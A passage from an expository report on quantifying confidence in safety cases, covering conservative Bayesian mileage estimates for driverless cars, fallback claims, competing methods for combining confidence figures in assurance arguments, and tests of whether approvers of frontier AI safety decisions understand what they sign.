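A death during the test greatly increases the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car could do better than one death in a million billion miles. With 90% prior confidence, their formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles if one person dies, up from 69 million if no one does. The increase is so large because a death changes the worst case. The assessor has not said how much safer than the goal a good car might be, so the most pessimistic reading after a death is that a good car would almost never kill anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that this car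 is not a good one.

The worst prior also depends on what the assessor wants to know. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is pessimistic about whether a car meets a limit can be too optimistic about its average failure rate. An approver who wants to know the chance of a year without mishaps needs another calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) provides the mathematics for it.

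### When a clean record lowers confidence

Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who are not certain that their tests are independent. Conservative confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, but if the assessor even slightly suspects that successes come in clusters, confidence eventually peaks and then falls towards zero.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails on average once in 100,000 trials, independently each time. The assessor gives the other 1% to the possibility that the system has a failure rate of one in 1,000, but the tests are so alike that it passes all of them or none. After 100,000 clean trials, the assessor should still be 97% confident in the first explanation. After a million clean trials, that confidence should fall below 0.5%, because about ten failures would be expected under the first explanation, while the second gives a 99.9% chance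 of none.

That fall would be much smaller if the assessor believed that the software might have no faults, because faultless software would also pass every test. Some engineers can defend that belief about a simple program they have proved correct, but it is hard to defend about a trained model. The result also concerns the most pessimistic assessor, and few approvers would lose confidence because a system kept working. In practice, the result is a reason to check a record that seems too good, in case the tests were too easy or somebody overlooked failures.

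### What could justify the prior

The figure of 69 million miles applies only if there is reason to be 90% confident, before any road test, that the car will cause no more than one death in about 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from a separate safety system that can stop the car. Such a system could be simple enough to work without machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. The assessor would then find out what share of similar systems that had passed similar checks had really been free of dangerous faults, and lower that figure somewhat to allow for poor data. The assessor could raise it again after trouble-free simulation.

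This is a reasonable way to argue about the part of the car that engineers can verify. But a system that stops the car has to detect when stopping is necessary, and if it relies on the same trained detector as the rest of the car, it will miss the same pedestrians. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a motorway. And the record of driverless cars is too short to show how often such arguments turn out to be right. Zhao and colleagues think that people can reasonably defend beliefs of this form, but they do not claim this for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers. Their figure of 69 million miles is therefore better read as an illustration of the method than as a target for regulators.

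### The risk in early use

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have to show that failures are rarer than any test before approval could confirm. They rely on careful design and checking, and sometimes they are wrong, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) ask how much risk people should expect from a new system when the claim about its safety might be false.

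Let c be the approver's confidence that the claim is true, q the claimed failure probability per demand, and w the worst plausible failure probability if the claim is false. On the next use, there are two possibilities. With probability c, the claim is true and the chance of a mishap is at most q. With probability 1 − c, it is false and the chance is at most w. The overall chance of a mishap is therefore no more than:

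c × q + (1 − c) × w

Suppose an approver is 99% confident in a claim of one mishap in a billion uses, and the rate could be as high as one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The 1% chance that the claim is wrong adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the upper bound on the chance of a mishap per use. The claimed rate itself adds only about one in a billion, so the bound is about 10,000 times the claimed rate.

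| Change to the example | Bound on the risk of the next use |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| The claim is 1 in a trillion, not 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Confidence in the claim is 99.9% | 1 in a million |
| The worst case is 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Halving the doubt almost halves the bound, but making the claim a thousand times stricter hardly changes it, because the claim affects only the first part of the sum. The stricter claim may even raise the bound if it is harder to support and confidence in it is lower.

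Choosing a value for w in the formula can be difficult. If the approver cannot rule out a system that fails every time, w is 1 and the bound in the example rises to about 1 in 100. Decades of accident records help show how bad a wrongly certified aircraft design can be. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable history, and people use it in many more ways.

As a system operates without failing, the bound on its probability of failure falls. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands and will not rule out any worse figure. Before the system is used, the bound is about 1 in 95. After only 50 demands without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,750, because a very bad system would probably have failed by then. Further success brings the bound closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below it, because the expert has expressed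 no belief in a lower failure rate. The bound falls more slowly when the expert has more doubt. With 80% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 1,000 demands without a failure to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000. A developer can use this to justify starting with a small fleet and enlarging it as the record grows, but the first users still face the higher risk.

### Fallback claims

Most of the early risk comes from the chance that the main claim is false, so it helps to have a fallback claim. This is a weaker claim, supported by its own evidence, that is likely to be true even if the main one is false.

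In the example, suppose the developer can also show that, if the main claim is false, there is a 95% chance that the system still fails no more than once in a million uses. The worst case of one in a thousand then applies only to the remaining 5% of that 1%. The bound becomes:

0.99 × (1 in a billion) + 0.01 × [0.95 × (1 in a million) + 0.05 × (1 in a thousand)]

This is about 1 in 2 million, about 20 times lower than before. The fallback claim reduces the bound far more than making the main claim a thousand times stricter would, even though the fallback is a thousand times weaker than the main claim.

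In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) points out that safety analyses often already contain material for fallback claims, which matter if the main claim is wrong. This material would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and he thinks they are right. For a driverless car, it might include evidence that a separate emergency brake works or that low speeds make most collisions survivable. A fallback claim helps less if it shares a mistake with the main claim.

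A safety case can sometimes succeed by making a weaker claim, as it did at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, the station's computerised protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, partly because the plant's simpler hard-wired system could support a stronger claim. The regulator accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it.

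*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a similar choice for developers of frontier AI. They can claim, probably with low confidence, that a model poses no risk of cyberattacks, or they can claim with more confidence that the probability of harm above a certain size is below a certain percentage. The second claim may give an approver better grounds for a decision, even though it sounds less reassuring.

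### How much detail the failure records contain

All these calculations use counts of failures, which can leave out important details, such as the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a driverless car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can intervene when there is no danger (a false alarm) or miss a real danger. Some logs record which of these errors happened, while others record only that the monitor was wrong.

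In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one mistake in 9 billion decisions. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, the type of log doesn't affect the result. They then suppose that the first mistake comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, and work out how many more correct decisions would bring the assessor back to 95% confidence in the limit on the mistake rate that the mistake-free record had supported.

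| What the log records | What the assessor believes about rare mistakes | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the monitor was wrong | Either of the beliefs below | About 10 billion |
| The type of mistake | Even a good monitor sometimes makes each type | About 10 trillion |
| The type of mistake | A good monitor might never make one of the types | No number is enough |

In the last row, the vaguer log leads to higher confidence because the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor never misses a danger and makes only rare false alarms. If the log records a miss, on the most pessimistic reading the monitor cannot be a good one, and no later success can change that. If the log records only "a mistake", that mistake might have been a false alarm, so the assessor keeps some confidence. An assessor who uses the vaguer log can therefore be too optimistic, even with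 a method meant to be conservative.

The infinite figure depends on an extreme belief, which an assessor could reject by showing that similar monitors make both types of mistake. The numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from accident rates. Salako and Muhammad also assume that people classify each mistake correctly. After the monitor makes a car brake, someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise, and they may get it wrong.

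If the test records don't show whether each mistake was a false alarm or a miss, and that detail cannot be recovered, one recommended approach is to repeat the calculation for each possible combination and use the lowest confidence that results. Two unexplained mistakes, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses or one of each. It is much easier to decide what to record before testing starts, and an approver can make that a condition of accepting the test.

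### Whether priors are just guesswork

Somebody has to supply the 90%, and changing this one number moves the answer from 69 million miles to 476 million. The developer usually knows the system best but also gains the most from a high figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to state even one or two such beliefs and are very poor at judging extremely small probabilities.

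There is also an ethical objection. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that developers expose road users to undue risk when they justify further testing by a clean record so far, or by a belief that the car is probably perfect. A car ten times as dangerous as human drivers would almost certainly fail the 69-million-mile test, but it would do so by killing someone, on average after about 9 million miles. Koopman would prefer developers to build confidence in the safety case before relying on miles driven.

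Defenders of the method reply that it requires much less guesswork than ordinary Bayesian inference, because the assessor states only a few beliefs and must justify them. Salako and Muhammad point to formal procedures for questioning experts, which a major American study of nuclear risk used where data were lacking. They also recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible priors. The exact figure matters only if the decision changes, in which case the approver has learned which belief needs better evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, so that the figures have some basis in experience.

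An approver who refuses to use a prior still has to judge how far to trust a car after the test, because the zero-failure rule requires the same 275 million miles for a carefully designed car and a carelessly designed one. That is a good reason to state the judgement openly, but it does not make any particular figure correct. Procedures for questioning experts cannot replace a track record, and machine learning's track record is still short.

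An approver can also run the calculation backwards to find how confident they would need to have been before testing. Suppose a company's cars have driven 20 million miles without a death, and the company claims 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. With the same goal of a car 100 times as safe, the conservative formula gives 95% only if the approver was already about 94% confident that the cars met that goal before the driving began. The 20 million miles add only about one percentage point, so the approver should spend most of the review examining the reasons for that initial confidence.

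## Giving a figure for confidence in the whole argument

A test result usually supports one claim, but a safety case may contain hundreds. An approver who has judged each claim separately still needs to know how much confidence the claims together justify in the top claim. Small doubts about many claims can add up to a large doubt about the whole case.

Suppose the top claim is true only if ten other claims are all true, and an approver is 95% confident in each. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two claims can be false together, because the ten 5% doubts then add up, and 95% if the claims are either all true or all false, because there is then only one 5% doubt. The approver therefore has to judge how the claims are related as well as how likely each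 one is. Larger arguments also require more confidence in each claim. With 100 independent claims, the approver would have to be about 99.95% confident in each to be 95% confident in them all.

Engineers disagree about whether to calculate a figure for confidence in a whole safety argument. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example for each side. The example in favor is the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which failed partly because officials had understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. The example against is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Engineers had serious worries about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of the doubt.

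### How the methods combine judgements

The three sub-claims in the hospital's small safety case for a clot-finding tool are that the tool analyses nearly all eligible scans, that it flags at least 85% of visible clots, and that a radiologist still reads every scan in full. An assessor might be 90% confident in the first, 85% in the second and 80% in the third.

In a Bayesian network, an arrow from one claim to another shows that the first affects the second. The assessor states how likely each claim is, given the claims that affect it, and software calculates the rest. A hospital that sends its scans to the tool correctly may well be careful in other ways too. The assessor might therefore be 89% confident in the second sub-claim if the first is true, and 95% confident in the third if the first two are true. The chance that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, or 76%. If the sub-claims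 were independent, it would be 61%.

The assessor must also allow for the chance that all three sub-claims are true and the tool is still unsafe, for example because of false alarms. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a shortcut in which the assessor gives each sub-claim a weight and supplies one figure for the remaining doubt, instead of a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.

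In a Bayesian network, 80% confidence in a claim means a 20% chance that it is false. But the assessor may have no evidence that radiologists have become careless, but too few audits to rule it out. Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The table shows how an assessor might divide the doubt about the clot tool between the two.

| Sub-claim | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided |
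|---|---|---|---|
| The tool analyses nearly all eligible scans | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| The tool flags at least 85% of visible clots | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| A radiologist still reads every scan in full | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| All three, if independent | 61% | 10% | 29% |

The assessor gets the 61% by multiplying the figures in the first column, as in a Bayesian network with independent claims. For the 10%, the assessor multiplies the shares that do not contradict each claim (95%, 95% and 100%) to get 90%, then subtracts that from 100%. The Bayesian network gave a higher figure, 76%, because it allowed for the links between the sub-claims. Dempster–Shafer theory also separates the 29%, much of which more audits might settle, from the 10%, which reflects signs of a real problem.

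Dempster–Shafer theory can give implausible results when sources conflict. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The standard rule for combining evidence discards the conflicting evidence and scales up what is left, so the result is 100% belief in a tumour. Researchers have proposed many other rules, and the answer can depend on which one the assessor picks.

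Subjective logic uses the same three-way division, with different rules for different situations. It can also turn test results into the three shares. If a system succeeds r times and fails s times, the shares are:

- belief: r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief: s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2)

For the Dublin tool, which flagged 21 of 32 clots, belief is 62%, disbelief is 32% and uncertainty is 6%. If it had flagged 210 of 320, the uncertainty would be 0.6%. The uncertainty depends only on the size of the sample and doesn't account for whether the sample was representative.

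Certus, Diemert and Weber's own method, lets assessors express confidence in words. It has nine levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", and the assessor writes a rule for each step of the argument. One simple rule gives a claim the lowest level among its sub-claims. Under this rule, a top claim with ten sub-claims at "very high" is also rated "very high", and so is one with a hundred. This is like assuming ten claims at 95% confidence are either all true or all false, so small doubts can build up without lowering the top claim's rating.

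Assessors following Assurance 2.0, the method that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used, first check that the argument is logically sound. They then look for defeaters and either resolve them or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They calculate confidence only after this, using a formula that suits each step of the argument.

### The same figures in seven formulas

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the choice of formula matters by applying seven formulas to the same figures, the 90%, 85% and 80% used above.

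| How the sub-claims are related | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are linked | Add up the doubts and subtract from 100% | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidence figures | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the ones before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
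| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| They address the same concerns, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| They address the same concerns independently | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

For the clot tool, only the first three rows are suitable, because the hospital needs all three sub-claims to be true. The hospital cannot be more confident in all three than in the weakest, which is 80%. An assessor who chose the last row by mistake would report near-certainty.

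The averages are the easiest to misuse. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else. The assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the system deals with each, and the weighted average is 90.5%. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system will cope if exactly one of these situations arises. But confidence that it copes with all of them cannot be higher than 80%.

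### Subjective logic and traffic signs

Herd and Burton used subjective logic to examine a single performance figure in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024). They trained a neural network to classify photographs of German traffic signs and focused on signs for construction sites, where a self-driving car on a motorway should hand control back to the driver. The network recognized 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test, or 98%.

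Herd and Burton then asked how far to trust that figure. In subjective logic, an assessor can discount an opinion by multiplying its belief and disbelief by the level of trust in it. The amount removed from each is added to the uncertainty. Herd and Burton discounted the result first for errors in the network's confidence scores, and then for conditions that the data might not cover, such as fog or an icy road. They tried a range of assumed values for the data's coverage rather than measuring it.

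| Doubts included | 95% range for the share of signs recognized |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 95.6% to 99.1% |
| Sample size and the network's confidence scores | 94% to 99.4% |
| The same, if the data cover 99% of conditions | 91% to nearly 100% |
| The same, if the data cover 90% of conditions | 70% to nearly 100% |

Herd and Burton conclude that single figures tend to overstate performance, and that a safety engineer should assume the network recognizes at most 94% of construction signs. The warning is sensible, but their calculation was bound to support it. Discounting can only turn belief and disbelief into uncertainty, so every doubt they added widened the range. After the first discount, the top of the range also rose, and the central estimate stayed at about 98%. The results therefore show that the evidence does not rule out 94%, but they don't show that 98% is too high.

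The discount for confidence scores is also debatable, because a network can choose the right sign but give it a badly calibrated score, and the test had already counted every wrong choice. Data coverage is the more serious concern, because testing without fog cannot show how often the network makes mistakes in fog. Herd and Burton acknowledge that they have not yet checked how well their ranges match the real statistical uncertainty.

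### Assurance 2.0 and the risk of cyberattacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a published argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. According to that part, the developer would detect any new type of attack made possible by the model and take the model offline within seven days. The table shows the three steps this would take, with the study's invented confidence figures.

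| Step | Confidence in the claim, given the evidence | Confidence that the evidence is suitable | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Update the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh figure, 80%, is the confidence that no time is lost between the steps. Multiplying all seven gives 17%. The more cautious calculation adds up the doubts, which total 150%, so it leaves no confidence. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim by either calculation, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. That claim is only a small part of a much larger safety case.

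The 17% is not evidence about any real model, because the inputs were invented. To find a way of obtaining real inputs, the researchers adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of people and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst.

On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting website Metaculus. The researchers then asked the panel how likely eight doubts about the cyber argument were to prove justified. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the doubt that developers have a commercial reason not to shut a model down. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, so the procedure is reproducible. But copies of one model are likely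 to share its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Success at forecasting public events also doesn't show that the panel can judge technical doubts about a safety case.

Some of the inputs would be hard to estimate by any method. One depends on whether executives would switch off a profitable product under pressure, and another on types of attack that nobody has seen. The developer addresses unknown attacks by monitoring for them, but estimating the risk that remains if monitoring fails would require knowing how much harm those attacks could do.

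The researchers recommend using the numbers mainly to compare possible improvements, and do not trust the total as an absolute measure of confidence. For example, settling the doubt about whether the developer would detect attacks in time might raise the total from 17% to 25%, while settling the doubt about whether executives would follow the shutdown plan might raise it to 20%. These figures are also invented, but a developer could use the same calculation to decide which doubt to investigate first.

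### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The most thorough criticism of confidence figures is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway. They found 12 published methods, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages.

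For each method, they first tried to reproduce the inventors' worked example. They then changed the example to see whether the method would give an implausible answer, keeping the original weights and rules where they could so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They found implausible answers for nine of the 12 methods. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had an unsuitable one. The table shows three of the results, the first two from the same method.

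| What changed | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence on one of 21 hazards went from good to strongly unfavourable | 80% | 77% |
| The system and evidence stayed the same, but the list combined 19 of the hazards into one | 77% | 8% |
| Confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 85% to 0.1% | 89% | 86% |

In the first row, good evidence about 20 hazards hides a serious problem with the remaining one, so an approver who looked only at the total might never investigate it. In the second, the result depends on how someone chose to divide a list. In the third, an assessor who has almost no faith in the list of hazards is still 86% confident that the system is safe.

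Another method rated a hazard log by whether a second person had checked it and whether records of the staff's competence existed. A log by two completely incompetent engineers could score very high, because records showing their incompetence would count. A fourth method rated the frequency and severity of failures separately and did not account for whether the severe failures were the frequent ones. It therefore gave the same result for two systems even though one was at least 100,000 times as risky as the other.

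Graydon and Holloway also examined the evidence in favour of the methods and found very little. In an experiment on one method, 31 master's students assessed short arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers typically differed from the students' by about one point or a little less, roughly as much as the students' own answers varied when they repeated an assessment. But the experimenters had used the students' answers both to tune the method and to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, which shows only that they found it promising.

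A method that gives a few strange answers may still be no worse than unaided judgement, which can also go badly wrong. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might be accurate enough in most cases, but they say the people who propose it must show this. They suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different sound arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents. They see no justification for relying on these methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system until someone has done such studies.

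### What the replies settle

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply is that Assurance 2.0 would stop most of the bad examples before anyone calculated a confidence figure. Assessors who found strongly unfavourable evidence about one hazard would treat the argument as unsound and correct it, even if the evidence about the other 20 was good.

They also multiply confidence in the sub-claims by confidence in the conditions that each step depends on, which removes the implausible result. In the third row of the table, confidence in the sub-claims was 90%, so confidence in the top claim is 76.5% if confidence in the hazard list is 85%, and 0.09% if confidence in the list is 0.1%.

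Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about dividing up hazards is less convincing. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident about one hazard and 50% confident about another. The average is 72.5%. If someone splits the first hazard into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They consider this example contrived because arguments usually divide naturally and confidence in the smaller parts would change. A more reliable safeguard is to split the original hazard's weight among the ten parts, which keeps the average at 72.5%, although somebody must then justify the weights.

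The new method can also produce strange results. In one example, tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two are independent enough, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the second analysis supported the same conclusion. If the two were not independent, the assessor would still have the test results, so the figure should not fall below 95%.

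Bloomfield and Rushby have also stopped advising assessors to multiply confidence figures or add up doubts as a general rule, because both calculations give very low confidence for large arguments. The frontier AI study used both. But when Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined its seven-day claim, they concluded that multiplication was right in that case, since each step depends on the one before. They got 22% instead of 17% only because they left out the doubt about delays between the steps.

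Their reply corrects several faults in the calculations but does not include the studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. The reply presents the figures as an aid to comparing arguments and deciding where to direct effort, with logical soundness and the search for defeaters as the main tests. To use the figures in these ways, an assessor needs less accuracy than for a decision to approve.

### How long an assessment takes

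Graydon and Holloway also doubted that anyone could apply these methods to a full-sized safety case. Diemert and Weber made the first estimate of the work involved. They modelled an argument of about 350 nodes, close to the average of six published examples, and counted the judgements an assessor would have to make. They assumed that software would supply sensible defaults for four in five of the reasoning steps.

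| Method | Judgements | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 hours |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 hours |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 hours |

Diemert and Weber estimated the times by assuming five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each judgement about how claims combine. They chose these values by intuition and describe the results as rough illustrations. The judgements about evidence take up 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. An assessor who needed an hour to read and judge each of the 132 pieces of evidence would spend 132 hours on that part alone.

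The gap between the methods is just as sensitive to assumptions. The version of Dempster–Shafer theory in the comparison requires an assessor to judge whether to accept each piece of evidence and how sure they are, and the model allows five minutes for each judgement. If an assessor could make both judgements in the same five minutes, the total would drop from 26 hours to about 15, close to the totals for the other two methods. Certus could also take far longer than the table shows, because without shortcuts an assessor would have to make more than 10,000 judgements, compared with 971 for a Bayesian network and 1,716 for Dempster–Shafer theory.

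Diemert and Weber compared their own method with its competitors, and Diemert works for a company that develops software for managing safety cases. Their model is still useful because other people can enter their own figures for the time required. A few days would be a small part of the work of approving a driverless car, but may still be hard to justify to practitioners who distrust the resulting number.

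### What an approver can learn from 0.82

Suppose an assessor reports a confidence of 0.82 in the claim that a system is acceptably safe. If this is a probability, the assessor thinks there is an 18% chance that the claim is false. The figure does not mean that the system works safely 82% of the time. If the assessor used Dempster–Shafer theory, some or all of the remaining 18% may be undecided, so the approver should ask how much of it is evidence against the claim.

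The figure is useful only if the approver has already set a limit to compare it with. In the earlier example, the approver could accept at most a 4.8% chance that the system was unsafe, so 18% is far too high. The decision would change only if the assessor had overstated the doubt almost fourfold. An approver can therefore refuse based on a rough figure if it is far above the limit.

When the figure is closer to the limit, the approver can ask for it to be recalculated with different assumptions about how the claims are linked, as with different priors. If the results range from 0.75 to 0.98, they fall on both sides of the limit, so the approver can't use the figure to decide.

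A single figure also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. An argument scores 0.82 if one necessary claim is at 82% and the others are certain, or if it has 20 independent necessary claims, each at 99%. In the first case, one good test might be enough to justify approval. In the second, no single test could raise the total above about 0.83, so the developer would do better to simplify the argument or find a second line of support for it.

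A confidence figure of 0.82 does not show how much harm to expect if the safety claim is false. The approver needs separate evidence about that harm, because the same figure could be high enough for a small supervised trial of one system but too low for any use of another.

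## Measuring the approver's understanding and confidence

An assessor can calculate a reasonable confidence figure for a safety case even if the person who signs the approval has little idea what the figure depends on. The Nimrod's approvers signed off work they had read carelessly or not at all, so a sound safety case would not have made them any better informed. The writers of a sound argument probably understood the system, but its soundness is no evidence that the approver does.

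### Why the gap is growing

AI tools weaken even the evidence that the writers of a safety case understand it. Someone who built a safety case by hand had to work out how the claims fitted together. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that software can now produce claims, arguments and summaries of evidence that are consistent with each other but that nobody understands. Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on programming, where people who rely on AI can produce working code that they cannot correct or maintain. Nobody has measured the same effect among safety engineers.

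Approvers also have a lot to read in a short time. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) puts Anthropic's August 2026 report at 186 pages, nearly all of it new material. At two minutes a page, an approver would need more than six hours to read it, before checking any of the evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers of a safety case hundreds of pages long may look mainly at its presentation and neglect the argument.

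Having approvers do something that requires understanding the case is a better check than asking whether they understand it, which does not help much. Psychologists have found that people tend to think they know how something works until they have to explain it step by step, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Four things to understand and five abilities

Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues propose such a check in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The approver writes a short statement, set out like a small safety case, whose top claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make this decision". That claim has four sub-claims, one for each thing the approver must understand. The examples here are for a hospital's clot-finding tool.

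| What to understand | Example |
|---|---|
| The safety argument | Why the evidence supports using the tool as a second check |
| The system and its surroundings | How scans reach the tool, and who sees its alerts |
| The decision | What the hospital is approving, and what happens if it is wrong |
| The choice of decision | Why the hospital is considering this tool and not a second human reader |

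The first three count only if the fourth holds, because an approver could understand them perfectly and still be answering the wrong question. The method was tried on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The question at first was whether to deploy the agent, but a safety case for it could not be supported, and the question became whether to invest in better controls.

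For each of the four, the approver has to show five abilities. The table gives one of the researchers' tests for each ability.

| Ability | Test for the robotics company's approver |
|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how bad code could lead to harm |
| Explain | Write one page for a production-line operator, who must then answer basic questions correctly |
| Predict | Say which claims would weaken after each of six changes, such as a halving of the staff who check the code, and get at least five right or well reasoned |
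| Challenge | Find the two or three errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis |
| Revise | Suppose one measurement proves unreliable, and describe the smallest change that would restore support for the claims |

Some of the tests forbid AI assistance, so a fluent answer has to come from the approver.

Barrett and colleagues devised these tests but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. Nobody knows whether the tests are practical, or whether approvers who pass them make better decisions. The researchers used their own judgement to set the pass marks, such as five out of six. In some tests, approvers would mark their own answers or the project group would agree on a mark, and a group that shares the approver's mistake will not notice it.

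The trial did produce one encouraging result. Writing the statements led team members to admit gaps in their understanding of the safety case, even though they had worked on it themselves. One did not understand at all how the team had arrived at the top claim's target of 1 in 10,000. The safety case did not derive that target, so the exercise had exposed a fault in the argument as well as a gap in the team member's knowledge.

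### Relying on other people's understanding

No approver can reconstruct every part of a large safety case, so the method lets approvers rely on other people for some parts. They must say which parts these are, what role each plays in the argument, and why they trust the people who understand it. For example, a medical director might rely on a statistician for the confidence interval around the tool's sensitivity because the statistician has no stake in the purchase and has explained which assumptions the result depends on.

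Relying on someone else's understanding of a risk is harder to justify when the reliance forms a chain. A chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each may assume that the next person has understood the risk. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify such a chain, but they address the danger in one of their tests, which is to ask approvers what they would do if they learned that the technical team had not adequately understood a risk either.

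### A register of what the approver does not understand

Approvers also list what they do not understand. For each item, they rate how well they understand it (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and say whether the decision depends on understanding it. Here is an invented entry for the clot tool.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What do I not understand? | Whether the supplier tested the tool on scans like ours, taken at the same time after the contrast dye |
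| How well do I grasp it? | Only its role: I know that timing affects how many clots the tool finds |
| Does my decision depend on it? | Yes. On the Dublin figures, the tool would fall short of the 75% we require if most clots here were on scans taken later after the dye |
| What will I do? | Ask the supplier for separate results by timing, count our own scans of each type, and withhold approval until I have both |

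If the decision depends on something the approver doesn't understand, the approver has to learn it, rely on someone else and state why, or not decide. Other gaps in understanding only need to be recorded. For example, the medical director may not know how the layers of the neural network work, but only needs to know how well it performs.

The second question is harder to answer honestly. A director who has never heard that timing matters would either leave it off the list or mark it as unimportant. It would therefore be sensible for a radiologist to answer the question separately and compare answers with the director.

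Approvers also record any unease they cannot yet explain. For example, one member of the trial team was wary because the argument's five controls seemed to leave no gap. The approver looks for a cause, such as an awkward fact that someone has left out. If the unease remains after the search, it becomes a defeater.

### Private estimates and ranges

Unease is one sign of low felt confidence, but an approver can also express felt confidence as a number. Each person should write down an estimate privately before any discussion. Otherwise, if a senior colleague has just called the tool excellent, the next person's estimate may reflect that opinion more than the evidence.

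A common way to collect estimates from a group is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method. Participants discuss everyone's anonymous first estimates, then each privately make a second estimate, and an organiser combines the results. Researchers have used it to estimate the risk that AI will help criminals carry out cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts also had to explain their first estimates in writing. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and that the experts do not have to agree.

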